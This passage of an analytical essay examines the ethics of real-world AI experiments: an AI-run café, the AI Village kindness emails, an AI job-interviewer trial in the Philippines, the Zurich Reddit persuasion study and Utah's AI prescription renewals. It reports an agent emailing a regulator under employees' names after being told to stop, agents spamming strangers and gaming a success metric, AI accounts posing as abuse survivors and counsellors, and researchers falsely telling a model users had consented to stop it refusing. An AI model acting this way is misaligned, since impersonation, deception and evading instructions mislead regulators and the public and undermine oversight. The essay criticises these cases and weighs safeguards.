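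Defenders can also point out that first-time café owners make the same errors, such as submitting bad drawings, missing order deadlines and sending panicked emails. The police returned one sketch and Mona eventually got its permit, so the error may have caused only one extra review. Nobody has published a comparison between Mona and a new human owner, so neither side knows who makes more mistakes, though a human owner would probably have gone outside to look at the street before drawing it. A person who writes six confused emails also loses part of a morning, which discourages a seventh. An agent can write them in seconds, but each one still takes the recipient just as long to read.

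For Andon Labs, the most important objection to prior approval is that it would remove what the company is testing, as constant correction would have done at the San Francisco shop. One of its employees lives near the café but seldom comes by, because Mona is meant to manage without her. If the employee had approved every order, the ten orders might have become one. Read literally, Willison's remedy would require approval even for the daily bread order, since a baker has to act on it, so someone would need to be on duty whenever Mona was.

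A person can hold back a message without correcting it. Andon Labs would have seen the same weakness if an employee had stopped the invented sketch before it reached the police, or stopped an email signed with a colleague's name. The company would not see what happens next, such as how Mona responds when an official turns it down. An employee could play the official for the first application and send the real one later. That would be less realistic, but one rehearsed application is a small loss in an experiment that was still running after seven months.

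### Why officials are different

A permit office generally has to consider whatever an applicant properly submits, explain what is wrong and look at the next version. Unlike a supplier, it can't close Mona's account or raise its prices in response to careless applications. Taxpayers fund the extra work, and other applicants wait longer. The argument that suppliers are paid and can refuse therefore mostly doesn't apply to officials. The comparison with human error is more convincing, because permit offices do receive plenty of bad drawings from people.

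Officials also rely on what applicants tell them. When a supplier receives a wrong order, the buyer bears most of the cost, but if an official approves a wrong drawing, pedestrians who had nothing to do with the café may find tables blocking the pavement. In this case, the police caught the error in the drawing.

Permits also help to establish who is responsible for a business. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked in AP's report who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. An official who reads an email signed by an employee will naturally assume that the employee wrote it and stands behind it. Mona twice emailed the licensing department under employees' names, misrepresenting who was responsible and placing statements the two employees had not made in a regulator's file. A person should have read those emails before they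 went out, regardless of how EU law treats an AI that hires baristas.

### The AI Village emails

Each of Mona's messages went to someone with at least a business or official reason to hear from a café. In an earlier experiment, AI Village, AI agents sent messages to people who had no such reason. The non-profit Sage runs this public project, in which agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue goals that Sage's staff set. On 22 December 2025, Sage asked ten agents to do as many "random acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week.

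The agents mostly wrote thank-you emails. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) used the project's logs to reconstruct how one agent, Claude Opus 4.5, reached Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. It found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change, which exposes the author's email. On Christmas Day it emailed Pike and two other well-known language designers, Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, within half an hour. Pike posted that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry.

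AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own record, puts the total at hundreds of emails. That figure comes from an AI-written summary that carries a warning about possible errors. The record mentions one confirmed warm reply, from a chair-caning business. Van Rossum replied, "Stop." Dan Abramov, another programmer, asked the agent to tell the whole village that spamming people was not kindness.

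Sage had included a partial safeguard by counting an act only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents instead carefully documented that they had sent each email, which was much easier to prove. The rule also protected strangers poorly, because it applied only after they had received an email and gave the agents a reason to seek a reply. The emails did disclose that the sender was an AI and that conversations with it were published by default, but Pike could read this notice only after he had become part of the experiment.

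The operators could have foreseen this. In November, they had described how agents in the village sent about 300 emails in two weeks to charities and games journalists, most of them containing errors. Luckily, the agents had made up most of the addresses. Willison objected to the agents writing to strangers without human review, whether or not the emails contained errors. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied that the agents needed email to attempt real tasks, such as running a merchandise store or organising an event. He thought the emails had probably wasted very little of people's time, but conceded that the team should have acted sooner.

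On 26 December, Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents had already turned to preparing contributions to other people's software projects, which volunteers would have had to review. Thirty-seven minutes later, he banned proposed code changes and comments on GitHub, the site that hosts many such projects. The agents then built a web form where people could ask for help, and requested permission to launch it.

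The form was a better idea than the emails because people who used it would have chosen to take part. The ban was only an instruction. Willison first thought Sage should have disabled the email accounts, then realised that an agent with free use of a computer could open another account elsewhere. Binksmith says the village agents complied, but Mona impersonated colleagues again after being told to stop. An operator that relies on an instruction should therefore also check outgoing mail.

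Other agents have kept writing to strangers. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduces an email from an agent that said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. The agent said its rules forbade it from using its operator's identity or forging documents. Such rules would have covered Mona's emails to the licensing department, but they didn't stop this agent from emailing Schneier.

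### When a person should approve a message first

Willison's remedy is right for some messages and too broad for others. Four properties of an outbound action help to separate them.

The burden on the recipient includes the time spent reading the message and the work of correcting any mistake. Recipients can refuse if they are able to ignore the message or stop dealing with the sender without breaching a duty or facing a penalty. Reversibility is whether the effects of the message can be undone. A bakery can cancel an order before it starts baking, but a regulator that has acted on a false statement may not be able to undo the result. The number of people reached must be counted across all the agents and the whole experiment, because someone checking a single polite email to Pike might have approved it without seeing the problem, which was visible only in the total.

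A person should approve an AI's action beforehand if the recipient cannot refuse it or its effects would be hard to reverse. For other actions, the operator can set limits on cost and numbers before the experiment starts and require approval only for actions that exceed them.

| Action | Cost to recipient | Can they refuse? | Reversible? | People reached | Approval first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
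| Routine bread order within a budget | Ordinary paid work | Yes | Until baking starts | One supplier | No |
| Repeated changes to an order | Some unpaid work | Yes | Often | One supplier | Above a set number of changes |
| Permit application | An official's review | No | Usually, until the permit takes effect | One office, then passers-by | Yes |
| Thank-you emails to strangers | A minute or two each | Only after receiving one | Little to reverse | Hundreds | Yes, for the campaign as a whole |

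Emails sent in someone else's name need a stricter rule. Approval from someone at Andon Labs would not have made them acceptable, because the official would still have been deceived about who was writing. The named employee would have had to read the message and adopt it as their own.

At the café, this test would have required a person to review the outdoor seating application and the alcohol correspondence, but Mona could still have bought the eggs without review.

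## AI job interviewers tested on real applicants

An experiment in the Philippines was much larger than Andon Market and, unlike it, had both a human comparison group and approval from a university ethics committee. From March to June 2025, a recruitment company had an AI interview tens of thousands of applicants for real jobs. Brian Jabarian, then at the University of Chicago, and Luca Henkel, of Erasmus University Rotterdam, studied the outcomes. Their paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), reports that applicants interviewed by the AI were more likely to get a job than those interviewed by a human recruiter. The applicants had agreed to a job interview, but the paper doesn't show that they had agreed to take part in research.

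### How the experiment worked

The company, PSG Global Solutions, hires call-centre staff in the Philippines for American and European firms, at about $280 to $435 a month. It received 70,884 applications during the experiment, some from people who applied more than once. A computer randomly divided the 67,056 eligible applications into three groups. About 60% went to an AI voice agent called Anna and 20% to a human recruiter. For the remaining 20%, the applicant could choose between the two.

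Anna followed the same guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics such as commuting, work history and expected pay. Anna could also ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a half-hour test of language and analytical skills. After that, a recruiter reviewed the recording, transcript and test scores and decided whether to offer the applicant a job.

PSG decided that Anna would get three times as many applicants as the recruiters, and Jabarian and Henkel do not give its reasons. Two equal groups would have allowed a more precise comparison of AI and human interviews with the same number of people. PSG may have had a commercial motive. The researchers estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 at Philippine wages and an AI interview $1.30 at the lowest of three assumed prices, though at the highest price the AI would have cost more.

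### What applicants knew

Applicants in the AI and human groups received the same email invitation, in which a recruiter gave their name. Those in the AI group learned about Anna only when the call began. Anna introduced itself as the company's AI recruiter and said that a human would review the recording and make the final decision. It then asked, "Does that sound OK?"

This was more open than the approach of Luna, which sometimes told applicants it was an AI only if they asked. But the disclosure came after people had applied, passed a first screening and answered a message from a named person. Applicants who objected could end the call, but the paper describes no human interview for those who did.

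Anna asked applicants to accept an AI interviewer. Neither the invitations nor Anna's opening script mentions a study or random assignment. Economists call this kind of study a natural field experiment, which usually means the subjects don't know they are in one. On this evidence, applicants were told about the AI but did not give informed consent to the research.

The research also used what applicants said in their interviews. PSG gave raw transcripts to the researchers, who ran them through a Google language model, first to label the speakers and then to remove names, phone numbers and other identifying details. The interview guide covered emergency contacts, so some transcripts may have included details of relatives or friends who had not applied for a job. The university had a data-use agreement with PSG, but the applicants were not party to it.

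### Ethical review and preregistration

The University of Chicago's ethics committee approved the study on 7 January 2025, two months before it began, according to the researchers' registry entry, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025). The paper lists a second approval. The applicants therefore had the protection of prior ethics review, which the users in Facebook's mood experiment lacked. The paper does not explain how the committee handled consent, and the committee may have waived it.

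The researchers also preregistered the experiment, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. This makes it harder to test dozens of outcomes and report only the favourable ones. They submitted the registration on 6 March, a day before the experiment started, and uploaded a corrected plan on 25 March. The paper lists departures from the plan. For example, the researchers had expected about 27,000 applications and had not planned to analyse test scores because they did not know whether PSG would share them.

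Preregistration protects a study's readers more than the applicants in it. In the plan, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025), the "stopping rule" is to end data collection if the company forbids access to the data. The plan sets no number of failed calls or lost job offers that would pause the experiment. Under the plan, the researchers also don't control the proportion of applicants assigned to each group, so they could not have moved applicants back to human recruiters by themselves.

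On 1 August 2025, after the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid position as PSG's chief AI economist and a renewed five-year research partnership. The paper discloses this and states that PSG had no role in the analysis. Random assignment and a public plan make it harder for this tie to distort the main results, but it could still affect which results the researchers emphasise.

### What random assignment showed

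The 2025 version of the paper gives these results for the two groups that had no choice of interviewer:

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Average willingness to recommend the company, out of 10 | 8.84 | 8.97 |
| Reported gender discrimination in a survey | 5.98% | 3.30% |

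Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to receive an offer, or about one extra offer per 100 applications. Over 90% of applications in both groups led to no offer. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* repeats the 12% figure and adds that the people hired were no less productive. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, gives increases of 18% for both job starts and one-month retention, while the 2025 version of *Voice AI in Firms* gave 17% for retention. In *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes*, a Chicago Booth Review video from November 2026, Jabarian said the retention advantage lasted up to four months.

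Random assignment made the groups similar on average, so the small difference between them is very unlikely to come from the applicants. If PSG had simply switched to Anna in March and compared the results with February's, a new client or better applicants could have explained the change.

Among applicants who could choose their interviewer, those who chose Anna scored lower on both tests than those who chose a human. A company that tried the AI only on volunteers would therefore have given it weaker applicants and might have blamed the AI for the results.

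Most recruiters did not foresee the system's effect either, even though most of those surveyed had evaluated Anna's interviews. After the experiment, PSG asked 173 recruiters to guess the outcome. Only 15% expected AI interviews to produce more offers, and 48% expected worse retention.

The reason the AI group did better is less certain. Jabarian and Henkel think that Anna collected more useful information because it covered more topics and was more consistent. But this explanation relies on transcripts, and their analysis included transcripts for only 1,891 of the 13,557 applications in the human group, compared with roughly 27,000 of 40,103 in the AI group. The human interviews missing from the analysis may have differed from those included.

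The groups also differed in who judged the interview. When a recruiter conducted the interview, the same recruiter made the decision, while Anna's interviews were judged by a recruiter who had not been on the call. Some of the gain might have come from having someone other than the interviewer make the decision. A further group, in which one recruiter interviewed and another decided, could have tested this.

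The survey results are weaker still, because only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it, and those who hung up on Anna may have been less willing to do so. The lower rate of reported discrimination in the AI group is encouraging, but the finding depends on about ten people. There were 62 reports in the AI group and 22 in the much smaller human group, which would have had about 12 at the AI group's rate. Applicants found Anna less natural to talk to but rated the fairness of the interviews about the same.

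Later work raises doubts about how widely the results apply. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* points out that they come from one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, reports a study that found AI interviews change how candidates behave and fail to detect exaggeration. PSG's retention and productivity figures suggest that exaggeration did little damage in call-centre hiring, but it could matter more in jobs where employers rely heavily on what applicants claim to have done.

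### Letting applicants choose

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% chose Anna. Jabarian and Henkel present this as a sign that applicants did not resent the AI, but the two options also differed in scheduling. The web page offered an AI interview at the applicant's convenience, while a human interview depended on when a recruiter was free. *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, a recorded discussion of the paper, also suggests that scheduling explains the preference. Among applicants who came to a recruitment centre in person, for whom scheduling probably mattered less, 69% chose Anna, compared with 82% of those who applied remotely.

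The other 22% chose a human when they could. In the AI group, where applicants weren't given that choice, only about 5% of interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that many people who would have preferred a human went along with Anna anyway, so operators should be careful about treating a completed interview as consent.

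Choosing an interviewer can also count against an applicant. At the recruitment centres, recruiters asked applicants which interviewer they wanted, so they knew who had chosen the AI. A recruiter who noticed that weaker applicants tended to choose the AI might have marked down everyone who did. Any operator that offers a choice should hide each applicant's choice from the people who make the final decision. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes follow-up research on how firms and applicants share the gains from different ways of assigning interviewers.

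Letting all applicants choose their interviewer would have made PSG's comparison unfair, because different kinds of people would have ended up with each interviewer. Medical trials usually solve this by asking people beforehand whether they agree to random assignment. PSG could have asked this on its application form and given a human interviewer to anyone who declined. The results would then have applied only to applicants who agreed, and some people might have behaved differently because they knew about the study.

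*Skin-Deep Bias* (2026) used a simulated job interview, approved by the Technical University of Munich's review board, to test how people reacted to AI interviewers of different apparent race and sex. Because nobody's job depended on the interview, the study was less risky than a trial with real applicants, but it could not show whether an AI interviewer changes who gets hired or how long they stay.

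### The effect of leaving the decision to people

Leaving the decision to human recruiters made the experiment safer, because a recruiter could notice in the recording that Anna had misheard an answer and correct for it. The recruiters seem to have treated Anna's interviews with some caution. Among in-person applicants, a better interview score raised the chance of an offer by roughly 30% to 50% less when Anna had conducted the interview, depending on the statistical method. The recruiters gave more weight to the language test in those cases.

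This protection mainly helped applicants who reached the decision. A recruiter reviewed the application after the applicant had finished both the interview and the test, which a failed call could prevent. Anna broke down in about 7% of its interviews, or roughly 1,900 calls. About another 7% ended because the applicant did not meet a requirement, such as living close enough to the workplace. Anna was less strict than human recruiters, who cut interviews short for such reasons in about a quarter of the available transcripts. Even so, it could end some applications, and it is unclear whether anyone checked those calls.

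Because recruiters made the decisions, the experiment also couldn't show whether an AI would choose well by itself, or how applicants would react if it rejected them. PSG's results support using an AI to gather information for a recruiter, but a company can't use them to justify letting an AI reject people. Other researchers have begun to study these questions. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) presented 1,919 people with hiring processes in which an AI decided alone, advised a human or screened applicants first. Participants who doubted the employer's right to decide in this way were more inclined to withdraw. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, ran a field experiment that included AI assessment of applicants, but the applicants submitted their answers online instead of talking to an interviewer.

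### Do good results justify the design?

There is a good case for the experiment. More applicants got jobs in the group assigned to the AI, and survey respondents in both groups were about equally satisfied. PSG could probably have replaced every human interviewer with Anna without asking a committee. Some people would object more to the experiment than to that change, even though the change would have exposed more applicants to the AI and produced much weaker evidence. Random assignment was also a fair way to distribute a risk nobody could yet measure, because it prevented recruiters from sending the less promising applicants to the AI.

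But nobody knew in March 2025 that the AI group would do better. If Anna had reduced offers by 12%, applicants would have received about 420 fewer job offers under the same design. A committee has to judge a plan on what people know beforehand, so good results don't show that its judgement was right. PSG had tried Anna for some weeks before the experiment, and the researchers had examined early data to check that it was usable. They do not report whether those data showed how Anna affected applicants' chances. PSG could have started with a few thousand applicants and agreed to pause if too many calls failed.

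Some applicants also lost out, which the average does not show. At the human group's offer rate, 1,900 failed calls would correspond to about 165 job offers, although some of those applicants may have got another chance. Successful applicants may also have waited longer to start work, which matters to people without wages. Among people hired remotely, the median time from application to first working day was 22 days with Anna and 19 with a human, because recruiters took longer to decide on interviews they had not conducted. That three-day difference could be due to chance.

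PSG could have reduced these losses by offering a human interview to anyone who refused Anna or whose call failed. The researchers could still have compared all applicants by the group they were first randomly assigned to. They would then have measured the effect of offering an AI interview with a human alternative, which is arguably more useful for employers to know.

Such an alternative matters because an applicant who needs a job can hardly refuse the interview. PSG's jobs paid more than the local minimum wage, and some required no experience. Applicants often approached several recruitment firms at once, though, so those who hung up on Anna may still have had other prospects. People who already have a job can refuse more easily, and *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews* (Cawley, 2026) describes them avoiding such employers. A low refusal rate among unemployed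 applicants is therefore weak evidence that they consent.

In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?*, Jabarian called it a "big win" that PSG now uses random assignment when introducing its own AI. This should give PSG better evidence about how its systems affect applicants. But if PSG runs these experiments without a university, an ethics committee may never review them.

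## The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment: what an ethics committee can and cannot do

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a research team linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments on the discussion site Reddit, from accounts that looked like ordinary people's. Reddit users were not told that an AI had written the posts, whereas Anna told applicants in the Philippines that it was an AI. A university ethics committee had seen the plan and advised the team to follow the site's rules. The team broke those rules, and the committee had no power to prevent it.

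### Taking a person's place in a debate

The team chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies they find convincing, which gave the researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion. Volunteer moderators run the forum, and their rules forbid undisclosed AI content.

The AI took the place of a fellow forum member, whose influence depends partly on readers believing that they are talking to a person with some experience of the subject. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some of the people the accounts pretended to be, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Reddit later let the moderators release an archive of the comments.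 *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them and found that the AI claimed a personal identity or experience in 42.9%. Many of these claims were probably as mundane as "I work in tech", which appears in one of the published examples, but they were still false.

The researchers described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft they circulated anonymously and later withdrew. Software first filtered out posts that needed knowledge of recent events, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three versions of the AI. The generic version saw only the post. The personalised version also received another model's guesses at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning, based on their last 100 posts and comments. The team trained the third version on comments that had earned deltas. Each version produced 16 candidate replies,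 a further model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and the winning reply was posted after a delay of at least ten minutes.

A researcher read every comment before it appeared, to keep out anything harmful or unethical. Willison wanted this kind of check for messages to strangers, but here it let through a comment in which the AI posed as a trauma counsellor. The checkers were part of the team and had already accepted the deception, so they were unlikely to object to a deceptive comment that was well written.

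404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the profiling instructions, in which the team told the model that the users had given informed consent, "so do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns." None of the users had consented. The team probably made this false claim to stop the model from refusing. If so, it had foreseen the ethical objection.

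### The withdrawn results

The researchers started with 34 accounts. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that 21 of them were shadow-banned within two weeks, meaning that the accounts seemed to work normally but other people could not see their posts. The team carried on with the other 13. The moderators counted about 1,700 comments, while The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783. The released archive is smaller, perhaps because some comments had disappeared by then.

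The draft covers comments on 1,061 posts. The researchers discarded posts that were later deleted, which left 478.

| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a profile of the poster | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI that saw only the post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on past winning comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2–3% |

On these figures, the AI was roughly three to six times as persuasive as the average human reply. The gap is too large to be chance, but it may be exaggerated because the researchers excluded more than half of the posts they had answered. The Decoder's total of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments comes to about 7.7%, less than half the rate of the best version but nearly three times the human rate. Users also awarded deltas for arguments they found convincing at the time, and nobody checked whether their new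 opinions lasted.

Profiling the posters, the part of the study that intruded most on people's privacy, raised the success rate by about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. The researchers could not have been sure of this in advance, but they could have first tested replies written without profiling.

The invented identities weakened the study scientifically as well as ethically. A comment that begins with a false account of surviving abuse may persuade because the argument is good or because the reader doesn't want to contradict a survivor, and the experiment cannot separate the two. A version of the AI that was forbidden to invent a past would have shown how much the lies contributed, and would have been much easier to defend. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, called the project's quality "more than dubious" in Swissinfo's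 *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, adding that "bad science is bad ethics." His criticism is fair on this point, though harsh on a study that used random assignment and registered its plan in advance.

The draft warns that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities, on the grounds that no member of the forum suspected the accounts in this experiment. It does not mention that 21 of them, a majority, were shadow-banned within a fortnight, presumably by Reddit's automated detection.

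### What the committee saw and what it advised

In April 2024, a researcher then employed at Zurich presented the project to the Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences. The project consisted of four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate, and only one of them used AI accounts in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

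The team could not follow the last piece of advice, to comply with the forum's rules, and still run the experiment as designed, because the forum banned undisclosed AI. A committee with the power to refuse the study would have had to resolve this conflict before anyone posted a comment, whereas an advisory committee could point it out and leave the researchers to deal with it.

The researchers told the forum that the committee had approved their approach. The university's spokeswoman described the committee's assessments as recommendations that are not legally binding. Both descriptions fit the committee's rules of procedure, the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020). The committee can give a positive opinion, a negative one, or a positive one with conditions, but the rules set no penalty for ignoring a condition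 and give the committee no power to halt a study. At least seven specialists sit on the committee, most of them professors from the faculty whose research it reviews, and one must come from another faculty or institution. Other groups within the university also have representatives on it. The rules do not require a member who represents the public or the people under study.

Swiss law explains much of this weakness. Research on diseases, or on how the human body is built and works, needs approval from a cantonal ethics committee. Other research on people does not need this approval, as the University of Zurich tells its staff, though a funder or publisher may ask for a review. A study in which a fictitious abuse survivor argues with strangers therefore needs no official permission, although one that takes saliva samples usually does. In the United States, a review board's refusal would have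 been final for any study under the Common Rule.

Parts of the study also seem to have changed after the review. The moderators complained that the committee had reviewed a plan to use arguments based on people's values, and that the team switched to personalised arguments without returning to the committee. *University Research Ethical Approval Process Questioned after AI Study on r/ChangeMyView*, a social media post, raises the same concern, but neither the university nor the researchers have published the original application. The committee's rules said that researchers "should" submit a change if it raised a new ethical concern on a checklist, and left it to the researchers to notice when one did.

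According to the university, the lead researcher then left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and nobody employed or enrolled there worked on the project while it ran. The university concluded that the researchers were responsible. Yet in their draft, the researchers cited the Zurich committee's approval as a reason to trust the study. They thus continued to benefit from the review after leaving the institution that had carried it out. When the story broke, the canton's data protection commissioner could not tell whether to investigate the university or private individuals.

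Making the committee's decisions binding would have helped, but only if the committee had used its power well and still had some authority over a researcher who had moved away. It would also have a drawback, since the Zurich committee meets about every two months and most of the projects it sees are surveys and laboratory tasks that hardly need a veto. The University of Basel's *University Ethics Committee* describes a compromise in which review is compulsory for certain types of project, such as those involving minors. Projects that use undisclosed AI accounts in a real community would be a sensible addition.

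### After the disclosure

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators told the forum on 26 April, so some people had argued with software more than five months before they found out.

The moderators had complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The committee replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning but that publication was outside its control. It also argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, because the project "yields important insights" and the risks, such as trauma, were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed about the risks and called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

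No published evidence shows that a comment traumatised anyone, but in its reply the committee considered only what might happen to individual users. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to other people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, had joined because it was "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas", and told Ho that the experiment had left him feeling violated. This kind of harm affects the whole forum, including members who never interacted with the AI, and a review of only the risks to each participant will probably miss it.

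Reddit had more power than the committee and used it within days. It banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and promised formal legal demands. The researchers first defended breaking the rules as necessary, but later issued a "full and deeply felt apology". By the end of April, they had decided not to publish.

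The university announced that its committee would review studies more strictly and would coordinate with online communities before experiments on them. Five months later, the committee issued guidance, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), that does not mention such communities. It requires researchers who deceive people to tell them so and explain why immediately after collecting the data. Researchers who gather data covertly must obtain written permission to use it. Researchers still decide for themselves whether a change to a large project needs another review.

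### Would asking have spoiled the test?

The researchers' main defence was that people behave differently when they know someone may be trying to persuade them. Earlier experiments had mostly used paid volunteers in artificial settings, whereas a propagandist would not ask permission. The team considered the risk of AI persuasion serious enough to measure under real conditions. It also said that members of this forum ask for counterarguments, and that the research accounts posted 10 to 15 of the forum's about 7,000 daily comments.

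Psychology has long accepted some deception in research. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, set out the usual conditions in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The risk must be no greater than that of daily life, researchers must have no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be worth the loss of consent. Researchers must also tell participants about the deception as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst thought that the AI posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category.

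Hurst would also have required the researchers to get the moderators' permission, just as a researcher asks a school before studying its pupils. The moderators said they would have refused. They pointed to a list of studies they had helped with, and to OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without involving any members. They would not accept researchers manipulating people without asking. A team that expects a refusal has a practical reason not to ask, but it can hardly claim that it was impossible to seek the community's consent. The researchers could have told the moderators about the experiment and still kept individual posters unaware of it.

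A later experiment withheld information from people who had agreed to take part in research. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned some of them to a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. Participants knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, but they did not know that their own chatbot had started to argue against their views.

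Eight weeks of this moved opinions very slightly, by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single open argument with a chatbot at the end, which moved their opinions by 0.36. The hidden version raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it. Even so, its users rated the assistant as slightly more biased than other users did and were less willing to keep using it.

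The Reddit team could fairly reply that participants in this study were paid and knew they were talking to an AI, so it didn't test software that poses as a rape survivor. Their general suspicion may also have weakened the effect. But the study shows that people can consent to an experiment without being told what the treatment is. A forum could ask its members whether they would accept replies from undisclosed AI accounts at some point in the next six months, and researchers could then reply only to those who agreed. Volunteers would be more alert than other members at first, though probably less so by the fourth month.

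The results of Velez and colleagues also suggest that the Reddit setting was less typical than its defenders claimed. Open argument works well when people hear it out, which ChangeMyView's members come to the forum to do, but elsewhere people seldom give an AI the chance. The Zurich team broke the forum's rules and measured persuasion among people who had asked to be persuaded, under conditions quite different from the ordinary ones that were supposed to justify the secrecy.

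### Companies without a committee

The Zurich team at least received advice from an ethics committee, even if the advice was unwelcome. Companies such as Andon Labs often have no committee to advise them, and proposals to fill this gap are older than the current AI agents.

Ryan Calo, a law professor, suggested "consumer subject review boards" in 2013, when companies were starting to use customer data to find out how to influence their customers. Each company would have a small committee with varied expertise to check such projects against principles fixed in advance. Calo called the idea a thought experiment. He proposed no legal powers for the boards, so a board could block a project only if its company allowed it to.

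After the outcry over its mood experiment, Facebook said that it had needed to understand the emotional effect of its news feed, but according to Swissinfo it later admitted that it had gone about the study in the wrong way. In October 2014, it announced a review panel of senior researchers and staff from its engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams. Studies of particular groups, or of deeply personal subjects such as mental health, would need a closer review before starting. *Evolving the IRB*, a 2016 article by two Facebook employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described the system. A manager first decided whether a proposal needed review by the full panel, a standing group of five that included experts in law and ethics.

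Such a panel knows the product and can answer before a launch date, which an outside committee often can't. It can stop a project if management backs the panel. But its members work for the company that wants the results, and the public evidence about its work comes mainly from that company. Jackman and Kanerva described the procedure but not how often it had stopped a project. Without a record of a panel's decisions, outsiders cannot tell whether it never refuses a study because the researchers are excellent or because it has no real power.

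Stanford University tried using funding to enforce ethical review. Its Ethics and Society Review began with a grant programme for AI research, in which applicants had to describe the harm their project might do to society and how they would reduce it. A panel of academics from fields such as philosophy, medicine, sociology and computer science discussed this with them, and the university released the money only after the panel had finished. Withholding money is a simpler sanction than sending a warning letter a year later. The panel also considered effects on society, which American review boards are told to disregard. In a first trial covering 41 proposals, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021, 58% of the researchers surveyed said that the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to use it again. These are the opinions of people who wanted grants,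 and they don't show that any project became safer.

A company that pays for its own experiment has no grant to lose, but it usually depends on another company's model. The Zurich team used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Jaidka and Ahmed point out that OpenAI's usage policies restrict false online engagement and require that people be told when they are dealing with an automated system. A supplier could ask to see an independent review before letting a customer use its model to manage staff or pose as a member of the public. This would not work for models that anyone can download, such as Meta's, and suppliers may not want to turn customers away.

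More recent proposals focus on what an AI writes. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure rules are not enough and that auditors should examine how a system makes itself believable, for example by citing personal experience or claiming a profession. Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits that ask a chatbot the same questions over time to check for political slant. Both ideas are meant mainly for systems already in use, but a review committee could borrow them. Hurst admitted that a committee might not have foreseen an AI pretending to be a trauma therapist. The committee could have discovered this by asking to read a few hundred sample replies. The Zurich team's software wrote 16 replies for every post, and the team could have tested it on old discussions before posting anything on Reddit.

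## AI prescription renewals in Utah: setting intervention thresholds in advance

The University of Zurich's committee could only advise the Reddit researchers, but in Utah a state office reviewed an AI experiment before it began, can change its terms and can end it at any time for any reason. The experiment lets software from Doctronic, a health technology company, renew prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce called it the first state-approved programme in the country to give an AI a legal part in such decisions, in its press release *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The state announced the programme on 6 January 2026, but it had gone live in December, according to Deseret News (2026). Doctors check all of the AI's early decisions and a shrinking share of later ones. The state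 signed the agreement without setting a numerical threshold for reducing these checks, so somebody has to decide when the system has done well enough.

### The rules Utah waived

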